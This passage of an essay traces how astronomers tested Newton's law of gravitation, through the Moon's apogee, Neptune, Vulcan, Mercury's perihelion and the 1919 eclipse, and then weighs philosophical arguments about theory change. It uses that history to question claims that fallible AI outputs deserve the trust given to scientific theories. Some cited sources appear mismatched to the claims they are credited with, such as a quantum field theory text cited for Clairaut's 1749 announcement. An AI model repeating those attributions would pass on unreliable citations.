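Newton then calculated that if the Earth behaves like a spinning fluid of uniform density, its surface should be 17 miles farther from the centre at the equator than at the poles. Surveys by the Cassini family in France suggested instead that the Earth was stretched at the poles. In 1736 the French Academy of Sciences sent Pierre-Louis de Maupertuis and the mathematician Alexis-Claude Clairaut to Lapland to measure a degree of latitude, and their result supported Newton. The modern figure is 13 miles. Newton's was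 too high because the Earth's density is not uniform.

Anyone who wanted to change the law to fix one of these results had to make sure that the others still came out right.

The positions of the planets alone could not have singled out Newton's law. Smith lists seven methods of computing orbits that Newton knew in about 1680, all accurate to within about five arcminutes. Under Newton's law, Kepler's method would be exactly right for a planet attracted only by the Sun. Astronomers could therefore subtract the Keplerian motion and look for the cause of whatever was left. On Smith's account, this search was the real test of the law. A proposed cause had to have some other effect that astronomers could check, and if they could find no such cause, that counted against the law. Newton had similarly asked readers, in his fourth "rule of reasoning", to treat the law as exact, or very nearly so,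 until new phenomena corrected it.

### The Moon's apogee and a bad approximation

The Moon's orbit is roughly an ellipse, and its apogee is the point farthest from the Earth. The apogee moves because the whole ellipse turns in the direction of the Moon's motion, completing a turn in a little under nine years.

This turning is a delicate test of the inverse-square law. Newton showed that if a force varies as the distance to the power $n$, a body on a nearly circular orbit travels

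$$\frac{360^\circ}{\sqrt{3+n}}$$

from one farthest point to the next. When $n$ is exactly $-2$ the answer is 360 degrees, so the ellipse stays put. Any other exponent makes it turn. The Sun's pull on the Moon also makes it turn, and Newton tried to calculate by how much. He got half the observed rate. In the third edition of the *Principia* he added a remark that the real motion was about twice as fast.

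In the 1740s three of the best mathematicians in Europe repeated the calculation and found the same shortfall. Clairaut's version gave the apogee a period of about 19 years. They suspected different parts of the theory:

- Leonhard Euler thought the law itself was slightly wrong. He wrote that the evidence seemed to prove this "invincibly".
- Clairaut proposed in 1747 that a second force, falling off as the fourth power of the distance, acted alongside Newton's.
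- Jean le Rond d'Alembert kept the law and suspected a separate force such as magnetism, as *A Cassini pamphlet against Delambre on lunar libration and other issues* (2025) recounts. Newton had apparently considered magnetism too.

The Moon test already counted against Clairaut's proposal. To supply the missing motion, his extra force would have to be about 0.43% as strong as ordinary gravity at the Moon's distance. The ratio of the extra force to ordinary gravity grows as the inverse square of the distance, so at the Earth's surface, 60 times closer in, the extra force would be about 15 times ordinary gravity. Falling stones would then accelerate 16 times as fast as the Moon's motion implies. A different extra term might have avoided this problem, but only if it were nearly absent at the ground.

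Then Clairaut carried his calculation further. The Sun's pull alters the Moon's orbit, and the altered orbit changes the effect of the Sun's pull. He had neglected this as too small to matter. In the form that later astronomers gave to the calculation, the fraction of a turn that the apogee makes each month is

$$\tfrac{3}{4}m^2 + \tfrac{225}{32}m^3 + \tfrac{4071}{128}m^4 + \dots$$

where $m$ is the length of the month divided by the length of the year, or 0.0748. A number this small suggests that the first term should dominate. It doesn't, because the coefficients grow so quickly. The first three terms are 0.0042, 0.0029 and 0.0010. The first alone gives the apogee a period of 17.8 years, the first two give 10.5 years, and all three give 9.2. Further terms bring it down to the observed 8.85.

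Sterman's *Perturbative Quantum Field Theory* relates that in May 1749 Clairaut told the French Academy that Newton's law was right after all, once he included the terms he had left out. D'Alembert reached the same result with a more careful analysis. Euler, who had disagreed, suggested that the St Petersburg Academy hold a prize competition on whether the Moon's irregularities were compatible with Newton's theory. *Clairaut, Euler and the figure of the Earth* (2022) records that Clairaut won it in 1751.

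People settled this dispute without any new observation. They found the error in the mathematics used to derive the prediction from the law, because they could redo that mathematics line by line. Sailors and almanac-makers did not need to know where the error was. Tobias Mayer produced good lunar tables partly by fitting numbers to observations, but *A Cassini pamphlet against Delambre on lunar libration and other issues* points out that his tables left open whether Newton's law could account for all of the Moon's irregularities.

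The episode also made astronomers trust the law more. Euler wrote soon afterwards that if calculations for Jupiter and Saturn disagreed with observation, one should doubt the calculations before the theory. In 1785 Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that Euler was right about these planets by tracing their largest irregularity, a cycle lasting nearly 900 years, to terms that earlier calculations had left out. Trusting the law over the calculations was less helpful with Mercury.

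### Uranus and the prediction of Neptune

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. By the mid-1840s it was about 2 arcminutes from its calculated position, even after astronomers had allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. Berche and Medina (2024), in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, quote the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier on the explanations proposed at the time. Some blamed a resisting ether, a large moon of Uranus or an unknown planet. Others thought the law of gravitation might become less exact so far from the Sun.

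*Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) describes how Le Verrier first checked whether the anomaly in Uranus's motion came from an error in the calculation. He recalculated the motion with a fuller treatment of the pull of Jupiter and Saturn, but the anomaly remained. He then eliminated the rival explanations, which left an unseen body that acted continuously on Uranus and slowly changed its motion. His manuscripts on the problem run to about 1,300 pages.

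The timing of the anomaly revealed the planet's direction. Uranus is closer to the Sun and moves faster, so it overtook the unseen planet in about 1821. The planet pulled Uranus forwards before then and back afterwards. Le Verrier presented a first predicted position for the planet in Paris on 1 June 1846. According to *Game of Orbits* (2018), his letter reached Johann Galle at the Berlin observatory on 23 September. That night Galle called out the stars he saw while Heinrich d'Arrest, a student, checked them against a star map. Around midnight Galle called out one that wasn't on the map, within 1 degree of Le Verrier's position.

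Neptune passed several tests that did not involve Uranus. Through a telescope it appeared as a disc, as expected of a planet rather than a star. It had a moon, whose motion let astronomers calculate Neptune's mass. They later found that Neptune slightly disturbs Saturn.

These tests also exposed errors in the prediction. Le Verrier and John Couch Adams, who worked independently in England, both gave the new planet a mass much too large and an orbit much too elongated. Smith explains that the anomaly couldn't determine both the mass and the distance, since a heavier planet farther away has much the same effect on Uranus as a lighter one closer in. The predicted direction was accurate mainly because the observations were made both before and after Uranus overtook Neptune. Le Verrier was therefore partly lucky, but telescope observations would also have revealed the error if he had been wrong.

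### Mercury and the planet that was not there

The perihelion is the point of a planet's orbit closest to the Sun. Mercury's perihelion creeps forwards, and in 1859 Le Verrier found that it moved 38 arcseconds a century more than he could explain. Simon Newcomb, an American astronomer with more data, raised this to 42.95 in 1882, according to *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity*. Berche and Medina reproduce a later and more exact account, here slightly rounded:

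| Source of the motion | Arcseconds per century |
|---|---|
| Slow turning of the Earth's axis, which shifts the reference point | 5,025.6 |
| Pull of Venus | 277.9 |
| Pull of Jupiter | 153.6 |
| Pull of the Earth | 90.0 |
| All other known causes | 10.0 |
| Total expected | 5,557.2 |
| Observed | 5,599.7 |
| Unexplained | 42.6 ± 0.9 |

The unexplained part is less than 1% of the observed motion. Astronomers could detect it only because they had already identified and subtracted everything else, including the effects of planets hundreds of millions of kilometres away.

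Assuming that Venus was about 15% heavier would remove the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. But Venus also pulls on the Earth and Mars, so their predicted orbits would then be wrong. Le Verrier used the approach that had worked for Uranus and proposed a planet, or a belt of smaller bodies, between Mercury and the Sun. The proposed planet became known as Vulcan.

A small planet of mass $m$ at distance $a_V$ from the Sun would move Mercury's perihelion forwards in each orbit by roughly

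$$\frac{3\pi}{2}\,\frac{m}{M}\left(\frac{a_V}{a}\right)^2$$

radians, where $M$ is the Sun's mass and $a$ is Mercury's distance. Here too the anomaly fixes only a combination of mass and distance. A planet half as far from the Sun as Mercury would need roughly twice Mercury's mass, and one half as far again would need four times more. When a search failed, supporters could move Vulcan closer to the Sun, where the glare would hide it better.

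Observers looked for a dark spot crossing the face of the Sun, and some thought they had seen one. *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) mentions an 1879 list of real or supposed sightings of such bodies between 1761 and 1865. None led to a planet that other astronomers could find. Astronomers also searched during total eclipses, when the Moon blocks the Sun's glare, but found nothing.

Vulcan would also have moved the perihelia of Venus, the Earth and Mars because, like Neptune, it would pull on every planet. *And if Vulcan was a primordial black hole of planetary-mass ?* (2025) calculates these shifts for Le Verrier's version of Vulcan, and they differ from relativity's values by at least a factor of two. The paper still leaves open the possibility that Vulcan exists as a tiny black hole, which would explain why nobody has seen it.

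### Two repairs that fitted Mercury

The American astronomer Asaph Hall tried changing the law. In 1894 he proposed that gravity falls off with a power of the distance slightly greater than 2. The size of the change follows from Newton's formula for the turning of an orbit. If the power is $2+\delta$, then $n$ is $-(2+\delta)$ and the planet travels

$$\frac{360^\circ}{\sqrt{1-\delta}} \approx 360^\circ + 180^\circ\,\delta$$

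between one perihelion and the next. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so 43 arcseconds a century is 0.104 arcseconds an orbit. Dividing by 180 degrees, or 648,000 arcseconds, gives a $\delta$ of 0.00000016. Hall's exponent was accordingly 2.00000016.

This exponent fits Mercury because Hall chose it to do so. But the law applies to every body, including the Moon, which goes round the Earth about 1,340 times in a century. Over that time, Hall's exponent would add about 140 arcseconds to the motion of the Moon's apogee. In 1877 George William Hill, an American expert on the Moon's motion, estimated that observations fixed the motion of the perigee, the point opposite the apogee, to about one part in 500,000, or about 29 arcseconds a century. That is precise enough to detect the change Hall's exponent would cause.

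The calculation was again the weak point. Hill complained that no theoretical value yet matched the observations to within their precision. He devised a better method, Ernest Brown completed it in the early 1900s, and the results ruled out Hall's exponent. Berche and Medina add that the exponent also made the results for other planets worse.

Hugo von Seeliger, a German astronomer, kept Newton's law and in 1906 proposed that a cloud of dust around the Sun was affecting Mercury's orbit. This was more plausible than Vulcan, since there is dust there, which scatters sunlight and causes the zodiacal light, a faint glow visible after dusk or before dawn. But the dust had to be massive enough to shift Mercury's orbit without being brighter than this glow, and it would also pull on Venus. In 1919 the English geophysicist Harold Jeffreys concluded that dust that faint would have far too little mass.

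### Einstein's 43 arcseconds

In general relativity, mass bends space and time, and planets follow the straightest paths available to them. Albert Einstein published his result for Mercury on 18 November 1915. The easiest way to see the difference from Newton is to write $u$ for $1/r$ and $\varphi$ for the angle the planet has covered. Newton's law gives

$$\frac{d^2u}{d\varphi^2} + u = \frac{GM}{h^2}$$

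where $h$ is a constant of the orbit (its angular momentum per unit of mass). The solution is an ellipse that returns exactly to its starting point. Relativity adds one term:

$$\frac{d^2u}{d\varphi^2} + u = \frac{GM}{h^2} + \frac{3GM}{c^2}u^2$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. On a nearly circular orbit, $u$ stays close to a fixed value $1/p$, where $p$ is $a(1-e^2)$, $a$ is half the long axis and $e$ is the eccentricity. A small departure $w$ from that value then satisfies, very nearly,

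$$\frac{d^2w}{d\varphi^2} + \left(1-\frac{6GM}{c^2p}\right)w = 0$$

The planet therefore has to go slightly more than once around the Sun before it is at its closest again. The excess in each orbit is

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi GM}{c^2a(1-e^2)}$$

The same formula holds to this accuracy for more elongated orbits. For the Sun, $GM/c^2$ is 1.477 km, and multiplying by $6\pi$ gives 27.8 km. For Mercury, $a$ is 57.91 million km and $e$ is 0.2056, so $a(1-e^2)$ is 55.46 million km. Dividing the Sun's figure by Mercury's gives $5.02\times10^{-7}$ radians, or 0.1035 arcseconds, per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits a century, so the total is 43.0 arcseconds a century.

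Einstein's calculation has no free number that could be adjusted to fit Mercury's perihelion. $GM$ comes from the motions of the planets, $c$ from measurements of light, and $a$ and $e$ from the size and shape of Mercury's orbit. Hall, by contrast, had one free number, which he chose to fit Mercury's perihelion.

Einstein already knew the answer he needed, since the accepted value was then 45 ± 5 arcseconds. His theory's agreement with it still counts as evidence, because other theories had failed to give the right number. Berche and Medina quote a survey of attempts based on special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory, which does not include gravity. Several physicists got a sixth of the observed amount, and in 1912 Gunnar Nordström got a sixth of it in the wrong direction.

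Clairaut had been misled by an approximation, and Einstein had also used one. In January 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published an exact solution of Einstein's equations for a single spherical mass. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors*, note that this solution confirmed that Einstein's approximation was accurate.

The next table compares Hall's repair with relativity. It gives the extra turning of each orbit in arcseconds per century. (The relativistic figure for the Moon comes mostly from a related effect of the Sun.)

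| Orbit | Orbits per century | Hall's exponent | Relativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 415 | 43 | 43 |
| Venus | 163 | 17 | 8.6 |
| Earth | 100 | 10 | 3.8 |
| Moon around the Earth | about 1,340 | about 140 | about 2 |

An astronomer who had only the first row could not have chosen between them.

### The 1919 eclipse

Relativity also predicted an effect that nobody had measured. Starlight should bend as it passes the Sun, so stars near the Sun should appear slightly out of place during a total eclipse. For light that grazes the Sun's edge, the predicted angle is $4GM/(c^2R)$, or 1.75 arcseconds, where $M$ and $R$ are the Sun's mass and radius.

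Einstein had predicted half of this in 1911, before he had the full theory. *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse*, in Physics Today, explains that the British astronomers called the half value "Newtonian" because it follows from treating light like ordinary matter falling under Newton's law. The other half comes from the curvature that the Sun's mass produces. A third possibility was that gravity doesn't affect light at all.

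Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, and Arthur Eddington of Cambridge organised two expeditions for the eclipse of 29 May 1919. One went to Sobral in Brazil with two telescopes, and Eddington took another telescope to the island of Principe, off West Africa. They photographed the stars around the eclipsed Sun on glass plates and compared these with plates of the same stars taken at night. Their report, *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field* (Dyson, Eddington and Davidson, 1920), gave "probable errors", ranges with an even chance of containing the true value. The last column converts them to standard deviations.

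| Telescope | Plates used | Deflection at the Sun's edge | Probable error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch lens | 7 | 1.98″ | ±0.12″ | ±0.18″ |
| Principe, astrograph | 2 | 1.61″ | ±0.30″ | ±0.45″ |
| Sobral, astrograph | 16, then discarded | 0.93″ or 1.52″ | none given | none given |

The main instrument at Sobral was an astrograph, a telescope built for photographing stars. Its result of 0.93 was close to the Newtonian value. The team discarded it because the star images were out of focus during the eclipse, although the telescope was in focus again that evening. They suspected that the Sun's heat had distorted the mirror that fed light to the telescope. The distortion could also have changed the scale of the photographs, which is hard to tell apart from a deflection when the images are poor. The plates gave 0.93 if the scale had changed and 1.52 if it had not.

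In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that the discarded plates were about as good as Eddington's from Principe, and that they were discarded because of Eddington's enthusiasm for relativity. Many later books repeated the charge. It has some surface plausibility, since a biased scientist would throw out data that contradicted a favored theory.

The history doesn't fit the charge very well. Dyson, who directed the analysis of the Sobral plates at Greenwich, decided to exclude the poor ones, and *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019) notes that he did not share Eddington's bias. People have also been able to check the decision. In 1979 staff of the Royal Greenwich Observatory remeasured most of the surviving Sobral plates on a modern machine. The 1919 team had measured the poor plates in one direction only, and Kennefick's *Not Only Because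 of Theory* (2007) explains that measuring both directions made it much easier to separate the scale from the deflection. According to *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014), the discarded plates now gave 1.55 ± 0.34, consistent with Einstein's prediction.

Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody re-examined the numbers in the original report and found that Earman and Glymour had treated the scatter among the discarded plates as the plates' whole uncertainty, ignoring systematic error, which shifts all the plates together. The two accepted results combine to 1.93 ± 0.17, and all three combine to 1.90 ± 0.16. Even with Earman and Glymour's own uncertainty figure, the combined result is 1.82 ± 0.16, still almost six standard deviations from the Newtonian value. These combined values are only a rough guide, because nobody knows exactly how large the systematic errors are. They also depend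 mostly on seven photographs taken through one small lens. An American expedition to the 1922 eclipse in Australia supported the result.

One of Einstein's predictions still looked wrong in 1919. Light leaving the Sun should be slightly redder than light from the same atoms on Earth, but the best observer looking for this effect hadn't found it. Dyson and colleagues wrote that if this result was final, the theory would need considerable changes. Relativity became famous with this anomaly unresolved, and nobody measured the effect unambiguously until the 1960s.

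Later tests are far more precise. In 2002 Bruno Bertotti, Luciano Iess and Paolo Tortora tracked radio signals that passed close to the Sun as they travelled between the Earth and the Cassini spacecraft. They measured $\gamma$, which is 1 in general relativity and 0 for the "Newtonian" half deflection. In 2003 they reported that $\gamma-1$ is $(2.1\pm2.3)\times10^{-5}$.

### How wrong Newton's law is

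Newton's law follows from Einstein's equations when gravity is weak and bodies move much more slowly than light. In general relativity, the rate of a clock depends on the gravitational potential $\Phi$, a measure of how deep in a gravitational field the clock sits. When $\Phi$ is much smaller than $c^2$, the clock's rate relative to a distant one is close to $1+\Phi/c^2$. For a slow-moving body, the straightest path through space and time then reduces to an acceleration of

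$$\mathbf{a} = -\nabla\Phi$$

which means that the body accelerates in the direction in which the potential falls fastest. Einstein's field equations, in the same conditions, reduce to

$$\nabla^2\Phi = 4\pi G\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the density of matter. Outside a sphere of mass $M$ the solution is $\Phi=-GM/r$, and the acceleration is $GM/r^2$ towards the centre. This is Newton's law.

The terms left out of this derivation are smaller than the ones kept by factors of about $GM/(c^2r)$ and $v^2/c^2$, where $v$ is the body's speed, so we can estimate the error in Newton's law before using it. The first factor is about $7\times10^{-10}$ at the Earth's surface, $2.5\times10^{-8}$ at Mercury's distance from the Sun, $2\times10^{-6}$ at the Sun's edge and around 0.2 at the surface of a neutron star, a collapsed star about 20 km across. An engineer can safely use Newton's law for a bridge but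 needs relativity for satellite navigation, because uncorrected clocks on GPS satellites would gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, and light travels 11 km in that time.

Nobody before 1915 had this formula, and the track record of Newton's law was a less reliable guide. By the end of the nineteenth century astronomers could predict the positions of planets to within 2 or 3 arcseconds, and they could reasonably expect similar accuracy for the same planets the next year. But they had tested the law only on slow bodies in weak gravity, and it would have been a mistake to expect the same accuracy for light. Dyson and colleagues remark that the deviation from Newton's law is slight for Mercury but grows with speed until, for light, it doubles the bending of the path. The error for light was this large even though the Sun's gravity is weak by the formula's standard.

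### The same move, twice

This history also supports the comparison between AI outputs and scientific theories. Le Verrier could not tell from his reasoning alone that an unseen planet was the right answer for Uranus and the wrong one for Mercury. If anything, the success with Neptune made Vulcan more believable.

*RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science* describes how the search could have gone on. If astronomers can't find the planet, it may be too small to see without a bigger telescope. If the bigger telescope fails, dust may be hiding the planet, or a magnetic field may be disturbing the instruments. Each step is reasonable, and a discovery at any of them would have been a triumph for Newton. Smith's description of how astronomers tested the law has the same difficulty, because only a failure to find a cause counts against the law, and a search has no date by which it has failed.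 The black-hole version of Vulcan shows that somebody can still continue the search for that planet.

Physicists face similar choices now. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019), which reviews the case for an unseen planet far beyond Neptune, includes a section on Vulcan as a false alarm. Most astronomers explain the motions of galaxies by invoking unseen mass, called dark matter. Berche and Medina compare dark matter to an extra planet, and dark energy to a change in the law of gravity.

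So a defender of AI is right that astronomers could not tell in advance from the structure of Newton's theory which part was wrong. But it gave them a set of possible explanations, each with consequences they could look for elsewhere. Vulcan should have crossed the Sun, Hall's exponent should have moved the Moon's apogee, and Seeliger's dust should have glowed more brightly. Astronomers could rule out these explanations without knowing the right one.

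Finding the cause of a discrepancy could take a long time. Clairaut needed about two years to find his mistake, and Galle found Neptune less than four months after Le Verrier first announced a position, but explaining Mercury's orbit took 56 years. During those years astronomers knew that the orbit turned faster than Newton's law predicted, and by how much, so anyone compiling tables could add the missing arcseconds by hand and keep using Newton's law for the other planets.

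## What the replacement of theories does and does not show

Newton's law of gravitation was one of many theories that scientists used successfully for a long time and then replaced. People drew pessimistic conclusions from this pattern well before Einstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* quotes Leo Tolstoy, who wrote in 1893 that later generations would see some of the science of his day as his own generation saw medieval scholasticism. Critics in Paris were soon writing about the "bankruptcy of science". Defenders of AI instead use the pattern to argue that machines that are sometimes wrong can serve people well, as false theories did.

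### Successful theories that were false

Scientific realists hold that our best theories are at least approximately true and that the unseen things they describe, such as atoms, exist. Their main argument is that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) attacked the link between success and truth. He counted a theory as successful if it had explained a broad range of things and led to confirmed predictions. He then listed twelve theories that met this standard although their central terms, as far as we can now judge, referred to nothing real. The list includes the crystal spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, phlogiston (a substance that burning things supposedly gave off) and the ether that supposedly carried light waves.

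The ether is his best example. Augustin Fresnel's theory of light waves in the ether implied that the shadow of a round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. This startling prediction turned out to be correct. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell thought the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics, but physicists now believe it doesn't exist.

Philosophers usually read Laudan's paper as a pessimistic induction, which argues that present theories are probably false because most successful past ones were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his guess that for every successful past theory whose central terms still seem to refer to something, there were six whose terms don't. It also notes that philosophers disagree about whether he meant an induction. On a narrower reading, he needed only a few good examples to show that success doesn't guarantee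 truth.

Neither epicycles nor Newton's gravitation is on Laudan's list, but elsewhere in the paper he mentions Newtonian mechanics as a theory that we believe to be false but that was, and still is, highly successful. So even if his argument is right, it gives no reason to expect Newton's predictions for bridges and planets to start failing. It casts doubt on a theory's picture of the world much more than on its established uses. That helps the defender of AI, who can say that people need a machine's answers to work, whether or not the machine contains a true theory. However, this defence requires a record of answers that worked.

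### Alternatives nobody had thought of

Kyle Stanford, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), shifted attention from the theories to the people who choose between them. Scientists often accept an explanation because they have ruled out its rivals, but this method is reliable only if the true explanation is among the candidates. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, connects this to the physicist Pierre Duhem's question of whether anyone could ever dare to say that no other hypothesis is imaginable.

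Mercury's orbit shows how this can go wrong. Astronomers had good reasons to reject every explanation they considered, from Vulcan to Hall's exponent, but they had not thought of the correct one, curved space and time. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly been in this position, and concludes that today's fundamental theories probably have alternatives that fit the evidence equally well and that nobody has conceived.

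*Thinning the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”* (2025) describes the argument from unconceived alternatives as an induction from every field and period of science to the present and future. This breadth is also a weakness, because a failure to conceive of alternatives in astronomy may be little evidence of a similar failure in biochemistry. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) denies that history gives us evidence of plausible unconceived alternatives in particular fields. It argues that realists should instead show that such alternatives are unlikely, and suggests that science may supply that evidence in the long run. Finding the missing theories would also be much less of an upheaval if they kept most of what present theories tell us.

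### Is the list a fair sample?

The philosopher Peter Lewis argued that the pessimistic induction confuses two questions: how many successful theories are false, and how good success is as a test of truth. Suppose that there are 1,000 theories, of which 20 are true. All the true ones succeed, and so do 5% of the false ones. That gives 20 true successes and 49 false ones, so

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{successful}) = \frac{20}{20+49} \approx 0.29$$

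Most of the successful theories in this example are false, but success is still a good test because it screens out 95% of the false theories and none of the true ones. False theories outnumber true ones among the successes only because so few of the theories were true to begin with. If 980 of the 1,000 theories had been true, 980 true theories and one false one would have succeeded.

Other critics say that Laudan picked his examples to suit his conclusion. Moti Mizrahi collected 124 theories from various sources and drew 40 at random. Scientists still accepted 72% of them, had abandoned 15% and were debating the rest. The 72% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because every theory on Laudan's list would once have counted as accepted too.

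Ludwig Fahrbach made a better case from the growth of science. The number of papers has doubled every 15 to 20 years. If it doubles every 20 years, everything published more than 80 years ago is a sixteenth of the total, and Laudan's examples are all more than 80 years old. Fahrbach adds that hardly any of the most successful theories of the past 50 to 80 years have been replaced. Brad Wray replied that somebody could have argued the same way in 1890 or 1950 and would have been wrong.

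Wray's reply works only if science is always equally far from the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that his reasoning would make general relativity as likely to be replaced as Aristotle's crystal spheres, even though the evidence for general relativity is far stronger. Counting theories is a poor way to judge any one of them, and for the same reason a doctor would learn little about a particular diagnostic system from a general statistic about "AI error."

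### What survives a replacement

In 1900 the mathematician Henri Poincaré answered the talk of bankruptcy by pointing out that something of each old theory remains. In 1989 John Worrall revived this idea as structural realism, the view that successful theories get the mathematical relations between things right even when they are wrong about what the things are. The standard example is Fresnel's law for light reflecting off glass. For one of light's two polarisations, and ignoring a sign, the law is

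$$\frac{R}{I} = \frac{\sin(i-r)}{\sin(i+r)}$$

where $I$ and $R$ are the amplitudes of the incoming and reflected waves, and $i$ and $r$ are the angles that the light makes with the perpendicular before and after it enters the glass. Light that arrives at 45 degrees bends to about 28 degrees in ordinary glass. The ratio is then 0.30, and its square gives the reflected share of the light's energy, 9%. Fresnel took $R$ and $I$ to describe vibrations of the ether. In Maxwell's later theory they describe electric fields, but the equation and the 9% are the same.

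Newton's law survives as an approximation to Einstein's equations when gravity is weak and bodies move slowly. Even Ptolemy's model survives in part, since for Mars and Jupiter the ratio of his larger circle to his smaller one is the ratio of the planet's orbit to the Earth's.

However, structure alone may be too little to know. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that claiming only that some things stand in relations with a given structure tells us almost nothing, because we can arrange any large enough collection of things to fit that structure.

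Stanford has a different objection. He says we identify the successful parts of an old theory by looking for the parts we still believe, so the two must match. The philosopher Stathis Psillos replies with the case of Mercury. Newton's law accounted for about 531 arcseconds a century of the motion of Mercury's perihelion. Einstein knew this before he had his own theory and made sure the new theory kept that result. Psillos seems right about this example, although the successful parts of other theories may be harder to identify in advance.

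Users of a language model have no similar assurance when its developer replaces it. The new model may be more accurate overall and still get some questions wrong that the old one got right, and usually no equation shows which ones.

### Errors of different sizes

A student of English literature once wrote to the writer and biochemist Isaac Asimov that people in every century think they understand the universe and are always wrong. In *The Relativity of Wrong*, Asimov (1989) replied that it was wrong to think the Earth was flat and wrong to think it was a sphere, but that thinking these views equally wrong was more wrong than both.

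Asimov compares theories of the Earth's shape by how far the surface curves away from flat in a mile. On a flat Earth the figure is zero, and on a sphere of the Earth's size it is about 8 inches. The real Earth bulges at the equator, so the figure varies from 7.973 to 8.027 inches. In 1958, measurements from the satellite Vanguard I showed that the southern half of the bulge is slightly larger than the northern half, which changes the figure by millionths of an inch. Each correction was much smaller than the one before. Asimov concludes that theories are more incomplete than wrong.

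Predictions of the planets improved in a similar way:

| Theory | What astronomers compared | Error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | Position of Mars in sixteenth-century almanacs | up to about 5° | Gingerich |
| Kepler | Position of Mars | up to about 2′ | Gingerich, *The great Martian catastrophe* |
| Newton | Turning of Mercury's orbit | 43″ a century | Berche and Medina |
| Einstein | Turning of Mercury's orbit | 0.4″ a century, within the measurement uncertainty of 0.9″ | Berche and Medina |

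The errors for Ptolemy and Kepler are in a planet's position on a particular day, while those for Newton and Einstein build up slowly. An error that grows by 43″ a century takes about 280 years to reach 2′. Ptolemy's errors were often close to their maximum. In the 59 comparisons for Mars that Inference lists from Tycho's notebooks, the median Ptolemaic error is 3 degrees.

Asimov is right about predictions, but his claim that apparent revolutions usually come from small refinements is less convincing. Copernicus completely changed the picture of the heavens while hardly improving the accuracy of predictions. Realists want to say that the new picture was also closer to the truth, but Laudan complains that none of them has clearly explained what "approximately true" means for a picture. We can measure how far a predicted angle is from the observed one, but we have no comparable way to measure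 how close the claim that the Earth moves is to the truth.

### From "all provisional" to "all alike"

Calling a claim provisional means only that its probability of error is above zero. This is true of a claim with one chance in a million of being false and of a claim with nine chances in ten. So although relativity and a chatbot's answer are both provisional, and we rely on relativity, it doesn't follow that we have no grounds for refusing to rely on the chatbot.

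The size of the error matters too. An almanac that puts Mars 2 arcminutes from its true place is good enough for almost anyone, but one that is 5 degrees out may not be. Some AI outputs, such as predicted protein structures, can also be slightly out. But Asimov's defence does not help with errors like the six court decisions that a chatbot made up for the US attorney, because an invented case cannot be nearly right.

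People also need to know the conditions under which a claim fails. Over a distance $d$, a sphere of radius $R$ curves away from a flat surface by about

$$\frac{d^2}{2R}$$

The Earth's surface drops below a flat plane by 8 inches at one mile, 67 feet at ten miles and about a mile and a quarter at a hundred. A builder can ignore this curve, but a navigator has to account for it. Newton's law has a similar known limit, since its errors grow as gravity gets stronger and bodies move faster.

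Suppose two almanacs each give wrong positions on 2% of days. One is wrong only when Mars is near the Sun in the sky, so its users can avoid relying on it on those days. The other is wrong on random days, so its users have to check every entry or accept the risk each time. The first almanac is far more useful, even though both have the same error rate.

A defender of AI could answer that AI systems have earned reliance similar to that placed in scientific theories, even though not all uncertain claims are alike. Showing that a particular system has earned it requires evidence of how often, how badly and where the system errs, which the history of science can't supply.

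### What earns trust before a replacement arrives

People in 1800 could justify trusting Newton's law only by tests they could run at the time, because they did not have Einstein's theory to compare it with. Philosophers have tried to say which tests justify such trust.

Karl Popper's answer was that theories should be tested by risky predictions. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he contrasts Einstein's prediction about starlight, which the 1919 eclipse could have refuted, with the psychology of Alfred Adler, which explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Popper imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. Adler's theory could explain both, because the first man may have needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. If a theory would fit any outcome, the actual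 outcome gives it little support. Popper also denied that passing tests makes a theory any more likely to be true. Critics have found this hard to accept, because it seems to leave an engineer no reason to prefer a well-tested theory to an untested one.

Imre Lakatos judged whole series of theories, which he called research programmes. Scientists protect a programme's central ideas by changing the assumptions around them. The programme is progressive if these changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain known facts. The story in Patel's essay about astronomers who keep finding excuses for a missing planet comes originally from Lakatos.

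Halley's comet was one of his examples of progress. In 1705 Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet seen in 1682 would return around 1758. Clairaut calculated how much Jupiter and Saturn would delay it. In November 1758, before anyone could know the answer, he announced that the comet would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April 1759, give or take a month. It did so on 13 March, at the edge of his margin.

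Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, puts numbers on the strength of a test. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), a claim passes a severe test if the test would very probably have given a less favourable result had the claim been false. Take the best telescope at Sobral in 1919, which gave a deflection of 1.98″ with a standard deviation of 0.18″. For the claim that the true deflection is more than $d$, the severity is

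$$\Phi\left(\frac{1.98-d}{0.18}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a normally distributed measurement comes out less than $z$ standard deviations above its average. The claim that the deflection is more than the "Newtonian" 0.87″ has a severity of almost exactly 1. For "more than 1.5″" it is 0.996, and for "more than 1.9″" only 0.67. The same photographs are therefore strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. (The calculation ignores systematic error.)

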